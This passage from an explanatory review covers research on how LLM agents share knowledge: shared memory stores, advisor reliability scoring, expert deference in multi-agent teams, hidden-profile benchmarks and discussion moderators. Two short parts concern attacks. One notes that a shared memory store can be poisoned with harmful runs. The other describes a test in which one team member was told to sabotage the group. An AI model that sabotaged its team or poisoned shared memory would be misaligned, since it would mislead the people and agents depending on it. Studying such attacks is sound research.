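The improvement on household tasks is substantial, but on websites it is only two extra tasks out of 88. Agents benefited from earlier runs by both stronger and weaker models, and the size of the benefit was not significantly related to the gap in ability. Agents that could retrieve only runs from other types of household task still completed 60 per cent of their tasks. Whether a piece fitted the situation therefore mattered more than who had produced it. However, the store has no protection against someone deliberately adding harmful runs, in which case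 the source would matter a great deal.

Pooling works best for knowledge that many agents need and at least one has already acquired. The renewal agent could learn from a shared store how to fill in a quote, but it would find this customer's discount limit there only if an earlier agent had got it from Ruth or Tomas. Pooling also isn't always better than giving each agent its own memory. Wu and colleagues compared the two on coding tasks with Qwen3-32B, and the agents scored 49.4 with private memories and 48.6 with a shared one. The researchers suggest that lessons learned in one role can mislead an agent in another.

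*Hivemind*, proposed in November 2026, lies between a shared store and a directory. Each employee's AI assistant keeps its own memory, which other people's assistants can query within limits the employee sets. In the paper's example, Alice is struggling with a login system, and her assistant retrieves the reasoning Bob recorded when he solved the same problem three months earlier, without anyone interrupting him. A central server helps direct queries but never holds the knowledge.

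This design is based on the hypothesis that people share less when their employer can see everything they contribute. The evidence is mixed. One study cited in the paper found that monitoring intended to develop employees was associated with more sharing, and that monitoring intended to deter them had no significant effect. Because memories are kept separate, somebody's assistant still has to find Bob's, which, according to the paper, is the hardest part of a decentralised system. A prototype shows that the protocol can be built, but nobody has measured whether it helps a company.

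### When the record misleads

An advisor can keep a good score after their knowledge goes out of date. Feng and colleagues prove that the order in which results arrive makes no difference to BaRe-Mem's final estimate, so an answer from last year counts as much as one from this morning. In the simple version with one advisor, the score equals the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, all divided by the total number of answers plus one. If Tomas gives 100 right answers about discounts and then moves to another job, he would have to give 100 wrong ones before his score fell to zero, the level of a coin toss. The experiments kept the share of bad advice constant within each run, so they don't test this kind of decline.

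One remedy is to give older results less weight. If the weight of every earlier result falls by 10 per cent each time a new one arrives, seven wrong answers are enough to outweigh Tomas's 100 right ones. The drawback is that his rating then rests on the equivalent of about ten answers, so a few unlucky ones can ruin it. Stored knowledge also goes out of date. A shared store may still list the limit as 12 per cent long after Ruth and Tomas have changed it, whereas Ruth would give the new figure.

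Feedback is usually scarcer at work than in these experiments. BaRe-Mem improved noticeably after learning the correct answers to fewer than 1 per cent of its questions, but these still numbered up to about 170, and all six advisors answered each one. An agent that asks only one colleague a question learns only about that colleague's reliability. It would need about 200 checked answers from each of two colleagues to tell one who is right 60 per cent of the time from one who is right 50 per cent of the time, which would take more than a year and a half at one question per working day. The agent will therefore notice large differences between colleagues long before small ones. Until then, it can treat a job title or a relevant document as if it were a few past answers, and let real results gradually outweigh it.

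Feedback can also be one-sided. If Tomas says 15 when the limit is 12, finance rejects the quote and the agent learns that he was wrong. If he says 10, the quote goes through and the agent records a success, even though the company might lose the customer for lack of a better offer. Over time, colleagues who err on the low side will have better records. The agent could correct for this by occasionally asking a second person, though this would take up that person's time.

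Newcomers have no record. UCB1 tries everyone at least once, which is reasonable with eight colleagues but would take 400 questions in a company of 400. BaRe-Mem's ranking, by contrast, gives no bonus to untested workers, so a newcomer ranked below a proven worker gets a turn only when that worker fails. Software agents can prove themselves in trial runs, but with a new human colleague it is better to start with real questions on which a mistake would do little harm. The longer the agent will be working there, the more of these questions are worth sending, because it will have more chances to use what it learns about whom to ask.

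## Once the holder is found, does the knowledge get used?

An agent that knows to ask Ruth still has to get the discount limit from her and put it in the quote. In Incognita, agents often contacted the right colleague but didn't complete the task. Most research on this last stage uses groups of language models. Researchers give one member better information than the others, or give each member a different piece, and check whether the group's answer reflects what its members know.

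### One expert in a team of four

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four models. Each model first answered alone. The models then shared their answers, discussed them for four rounds and voted.

Three of the tasks come from studies of human groups. In two, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. Its error is the number of places each item is from its position in an official ranking, by NASA or the US Coast Guard, added up over all the items. In the third, a hidden profile, the team ranks four candidates for student president. One model, the expert, received the official reasoning about every item, or all the hidden facts about the candidates. The researchers compared teams that didn't know who the expert was, teams that did, and the expert working alone.

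These comparisons divide a team's shortfall into two parts:

- the *identification gap* is the improvement when the team learns who the expert is;
- the *leveraging gap* is the remaining difference between that team and the expert alone.

Suppose the correct order of four items is oxygen, water, map, rope. Working alone, the expert swaps the last two, so two items are each one place out and the error is 2. A team that knows who the expert is answers water, oxygen, rope, map, for an error of 4. A team that doesn't know answers rope, water, oxygen, map, for an error of 3 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 6. The identification gap, which a perfect directory would remove, is 6 − 4 = 2. The leveraging gap, which would remain, is 4 − 2 = 2.

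The table shows the average errors in the experiment, including those of teams in which all four members had the expert's information.

| Task | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Expert alone | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 25.1 | 25.4 | 14.8 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20.0 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

On the two survival tasks, naming the expert made almost no difference, and the leveraging gap was 10.6 places on each. Earlier studies that Pappu and colleagues cite found that human groups usually match their expert once they know who it is. The teams of four experts did about as well as one expert, so discussion alone doesn't ruin good information. On the student task, the teams that didn't know who the expert was had an error above 5, the average for a random ranking of four candidates.

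These teams ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which were small and already old. The wording of the instructions also mattered. The standard prompt told the team to start from the expert's ranking and change it only for a clear reason. An automatic search for better prompts produced one that told members to copy the expert by default, which cut the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone had an error of 13.6, so the new prompt removed two-thirds of the gap between the team and the expert, although Pappu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the discussion rather than the phrasing.

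### Stronger models and harder questions

The researchers repeated the test with other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks. The models differ in which questions they can answer, so the expert changes from question to question. A team that always recognised and followed the right member would answer every question that at least one member could answer alone.

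| Benchmark | Best model alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

When nobody named the expert, the teams fell short of the last column by 6.3 per cent (MMLU-Pro) to 41.1 per cent (Humanity's Last Exam, 19.5 of a possible 47.5 points). By the paper's figures, naming the expert reduced these losses to between 3.7 and 24.2 per cent, and closed more than half of the gap on three of the five benchmarks. Identifying the expert therefore mattered much more here than in the survival tasks. The paper's summary, however, gives the impression that the original losses remain after the team learns who the expert is.

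However, no real directory could give that much help, because the researchers chose the expert for each question by checking which model had answered it correctly. The prompt for SimpleQA also told the team that the expert's answer was known to be correct. Without this help, no team beat its best member. Most of the differences were only a point or two, but on MATH-500, discussing the questions with three weaker models lowered the score by more than ten points.

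### Splitting the difference

To find out why teams that knew their expert still fell short, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify what members said while discussing the three psychology tasks. On the Moon and student tasks, teams did better when non-experts deferred to the expert and worse when they proposed compromises (the correlations between compromise and the shortfall were 0.55 and 0.69). The pattern on the yacht task was similar but statistically unclear. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list, explaining that it was of little use because spacesuits control their own temperature. Another member acknowledged the point and proposed eighth place as a compromise.

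The correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors, because teams whose members started further from the expert had both more to compromise about and more errors to correct. But compromise is the wrong response when one party knows the fact. If last year's quote gives 15 per cent and Ruth says 12, an agent that settles on 13.5 will exceed the limit.

Larger teams fell further behind their expert. Across teams of two, four and eight, the correlation between team size and shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. The voting rule probably contributed, because an expert has one of two votes in the smallest teams and one of eight in the largest.

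The same habit may protect teams from bad advice. In another test, one member had the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team. The results barely worsened, perhaps because the others diluted the saboteur's advice just as they had diluted the expert's. The test had only three runs per condition. No member had expert information, so it doesn't show whether a team can follow an expert and resist a saboteur at the same time.

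An agent that consults Ruth privately is in a better position than these teams, since it has no vote to lose and no majority to please. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled what happens to a correct minority in a group. Let c be the chance that a member who disagrees with the majority states the majority's view anyway, and a the chance that this member then adopts it privately. Let γ be the net rate at which members who speak their minds and hear dissent move towards the right answer. A small correct minority grows only if

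c < γ / (γ + a)

For example, if γ is 0.2 and a is 0.3, the correct view dies out once members hide their disagreement more than 40 per cent of the time. The threshold disappears when each agent listens to only one other, because no other agents can then outvote the holder's correct statement. The seeker can still keep its old belief, however.

### Facts that never come up

In the survival tasks, the expert spoke but the others gave its answer too little weight. Groups can also fail earlier, when members never mention the facts that matter. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tests for this failure with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles like those psychologists have given to people.

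In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a town's residents. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies through a tunnel, and that North Hill has only a school without much privacy. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- the river is just below the bridge;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
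- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. No agent can work this out alone, and a fact such as the truck's destination may not seem worth mentioning.

Across 15 models, mostly from 2025, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single models that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67 per cent, but a model's ability to solve the tasks alone did not reliably predict how well it did in a group. On three of the tasks, people scored 38.5 per cent in groups and 60.4 per cent when they had all the facts. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3 per cent in groups and 73.3 per cent with all the facts on the same tasks, so it reasoned better than people from complete information but was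 worse at pooling information spread across a group.

Li and colleagues then used 18 tasks to find where the exchange broke down. When they made every agent state everything it knew in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so they had failed mainly to get the facts into the conversation. Weaker groups tended to agree on a choice before anyone had mentioned the hidden facts.

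Requiring the agents to share facts through a short procedure worked much better than asking them to share. On three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy was about 20 per cent with ordinary cooperative prompts, 37 per cent when the agents knew that others might have different information, and 47 per cent when the prompt told them to share everything. In the procedure, each agent spent two rounds stating one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks from 3.7 to 80 per cent, without telling any agent that the information was unevenly distributed.

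Newer models may not share facts more readily than older ones. In August and September 2026, Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on HiddenBench and other tasks. On the researchers' own hidden-profile task, models that reason before answering hid their disagreement less than GPT-4o-mini, but adopted the majority's answer more quickly and mostly shared evidence for the answer they already favoured. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from the discussion. A seeker should therefore ask a holder for evidence against its answer as well as evidence for it.

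### What a probability leaves out

Even a cooperative, honest reply can omit what the seeker needs if the seeker asks for the wrong thing. Chu and Shen (November 2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example with two agents. One knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and the other knows which type the company delivered. The two types are equally likely, and the type delivered is independent of the type ordered. Someone asks each agent how likely it is that the delivery matches the order.

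The first agent knows that the customer ordered type A connectors, and the chance that the company delivered type A is one half, so it puts the chance of a match at 50 per cent. It would have given the same answer if the customer had ordered type B. The second agent knows only which type was delivered, and it also answers 50 per cent either way. Both answers are correct, but they would be the same whichever types were ordered and delivered, so no method of combining them can reveal whether the connectors match. If each agent instead states the type it knows, they can tell for certain whether the two match.

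Chu and Shen measure the loss as the uncertainty that remains after the agents report their probabilities, minus the uncertainty that would remain if they shared all their facts:

loss = H(Y | probabilities) − H(Y | facts)

Here Y is whether the connectors match, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A choice between two equally likely answers has an entropy of one bit, so the loss is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all the available information about Y.

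In a harder version, the product also had to meet the customer's requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, compared with all 60 when the agents passed on the specifications. Two of the three models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, had calculated their own probabilities perfectly, so all their errors came from information the messages left out.

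A seeker needs only the agents' probabilities when each agent has independent evidence about the same question. Suppose a machine has a 50 per cent chance of being faulty, and three agents each have a sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each reading multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.7/0.3. The combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93 per cent. If each agent reports 70 per cent, a seeker that knows the starting odds can calculate the 93 per cent from their reports, whereas averaging the reports would give only 70 per cent.

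The renewal agent faces the same problem when Ruth knows only that the customer gets the public-sector limit and Tomas knows only what that limit is. If it asks each of them how likely a 13 per cent discount is to be allowed, both can only guess, so it should ask which limit applies to the customer and what that limit is.

The holder also needs to know what the seeker is looking for. In another test, one agent had an error code, another had a manual of 16 or 64 codes, and only a short message could be sent. When the manual's holder sent as many entries as would fit, the Qwen models answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the other agent sent its code first, they answered all 100 correctly. Fitting the whole manual into the message with a compact encoding worked just as well for manuals of this size. With 1,024 codes, Qwen3.5-27B received the whole manual but still got 3 of 25 answers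 wrong until the researchers gave it more room to reason. The smallest model, Gemma 4 E4B, often didn't send the code. These are small models and artificial tasks, but the information lost in the connector example doesn't depend on the model.

### A moderator for the discussion

One way to get hidden facts into a conversation is to add a moderator. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (August 2026), in *Consilience*, describe software that doesn't answer the question but decides after each message who should speak next and what to ask for. Every agent privately reports how likely it considers each option. From these reports and the conversation so far, the software estimates how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, and whether the last message added anything new. In its simplest version, it then follows fixed rules:

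- if the group is confident but has little new evidence, ask someone to challenge the leading answer;
- if members disagree strongly, ask for an explanation of the disagreement;
- if the discussion is repeating itself, ask for a fact nobody has mentioned;
- otherwise, invite someone who has said little to share evidence.

The first two requests go to the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and the other two go to whoever has spoken least. The table shows the share of group decisions on HiddenBench that were correct, averaged over 12 models from Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

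| Procedure | Correct |
|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 9% |
| Discussion in fixed turns | 26% |
| Every agent has all the facts, no discussion | 70% |
| Consilience with fixed rules | 83% |

Moderated groups did even better than agents that started with every fact. Babu and colleagues suggest that models use evidence better when it arrives in stages. The gain over fixed turns was smaller on travel-planning tasks that the researchers generated. Groups with fixed turns made the right decision 50 per cent of the time, and groups using the best version of Consilience did so 67 per cent of the time. A version of Consilience that learned its rules from five HiddenBench tasks reached 73 per cent on the other 60.

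The software also checks its choices by trying every possible request in a separate copy of the conversation. If its first choice does much worse than the best alternative, it switches. The check has a statistical guarantee, but it covers only the software's own score for the state of the discussion, not whether the final answer is right. The check also can't be used with human colleagues, because someone like Ruth would remember the trial requests. But it seems to add little. Without it, the same rules averaged 82 per cent on the same 12 models.

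The rule of turning to the quietest member suits a test in which every agent has a private clue. It would work less well for the renewal agent, because six of its eight colleagues know nothing about the limit, even if they have said little.

### When to defer and when to average

When two people have decided a discount limit, guesses from colleagues who weren't there deserve no weight. But when the agent needs an estimate, several people can each know something about the answer. Suppose it asks four colleagues how many days a customer will take to sign, and their errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The best forecaster is typically 2 days out. If the other three are typically 4 days out, the simple average of all four is typically √(2² + 3 × 4²) / 4 = 1.8 days out, slightly better than the best forecaster alone. If the other three are typically 6 days out,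 the average is typically 2.6 days out, and the agent should defer to the best forecaster.

A weighted average does better than either. In the second case, the agent should weight each estimate by one divided by the square of its typical error. The best forecaster then gets 75 per cent of the weight, and the result is typically off by 1.7 days. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) used a related method on 375 questions from prediction markets. Its agents each received some private evidence, exchanged their reasons and combined their forecasts according to confidence. Their Brier scores, which measure the squared error of probability forecasts, were 12 to 18 per cent better than those of the strongest rival methods. Most of the benefit from discussion disappeared when all the agents had the same evidence.

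Goldman's warning about experts who follow one another applies to averaging too. If the three 70 per cent reports about the machine all came from one sensor, the probability of a fault would still be 70 per cent, not 93. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) gives the same warning about counting how many agents repeat a fact.

Discussion can beat both deferring and averaging when members can recognise a correct argument. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) let teams of older models learn from practice how to organise their discussions. On five sets of mathematics and physics problems, one team averaged 66.7 per cent, compared with 48.8 for its best member and 59.0 for a perfect choice among the answers its members gave alone, so it must have solved some problems that no member had solved. Across eight benchmarks, teams gained most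 over their best member where outside models could most easily tell correct solutions from wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.90). This may also explain why HiddenBench groups used the facts once they heard them, while the survival teams resisted their expert. Anyone can see that a fire blocking the way to the tunnel rules the tunnel out, but it is hard to prove that a heating unit belongs near the bottom of a list.

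Deferring to a named expert is only as safe as the information about who the expert is. Models may also give labels too much weight. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from human experts than to the same advice labelled as coming from other models. If the staff directory wrongly lists the account manager as the person who sets discount limits, an agent that copies the named expert will offer the account manager's 15 per cent. Where a mistake would be expensive, the agent should ask a second person who is likely to know independently. If that person says 12 per cent, the agent should ask both where their figures come from.
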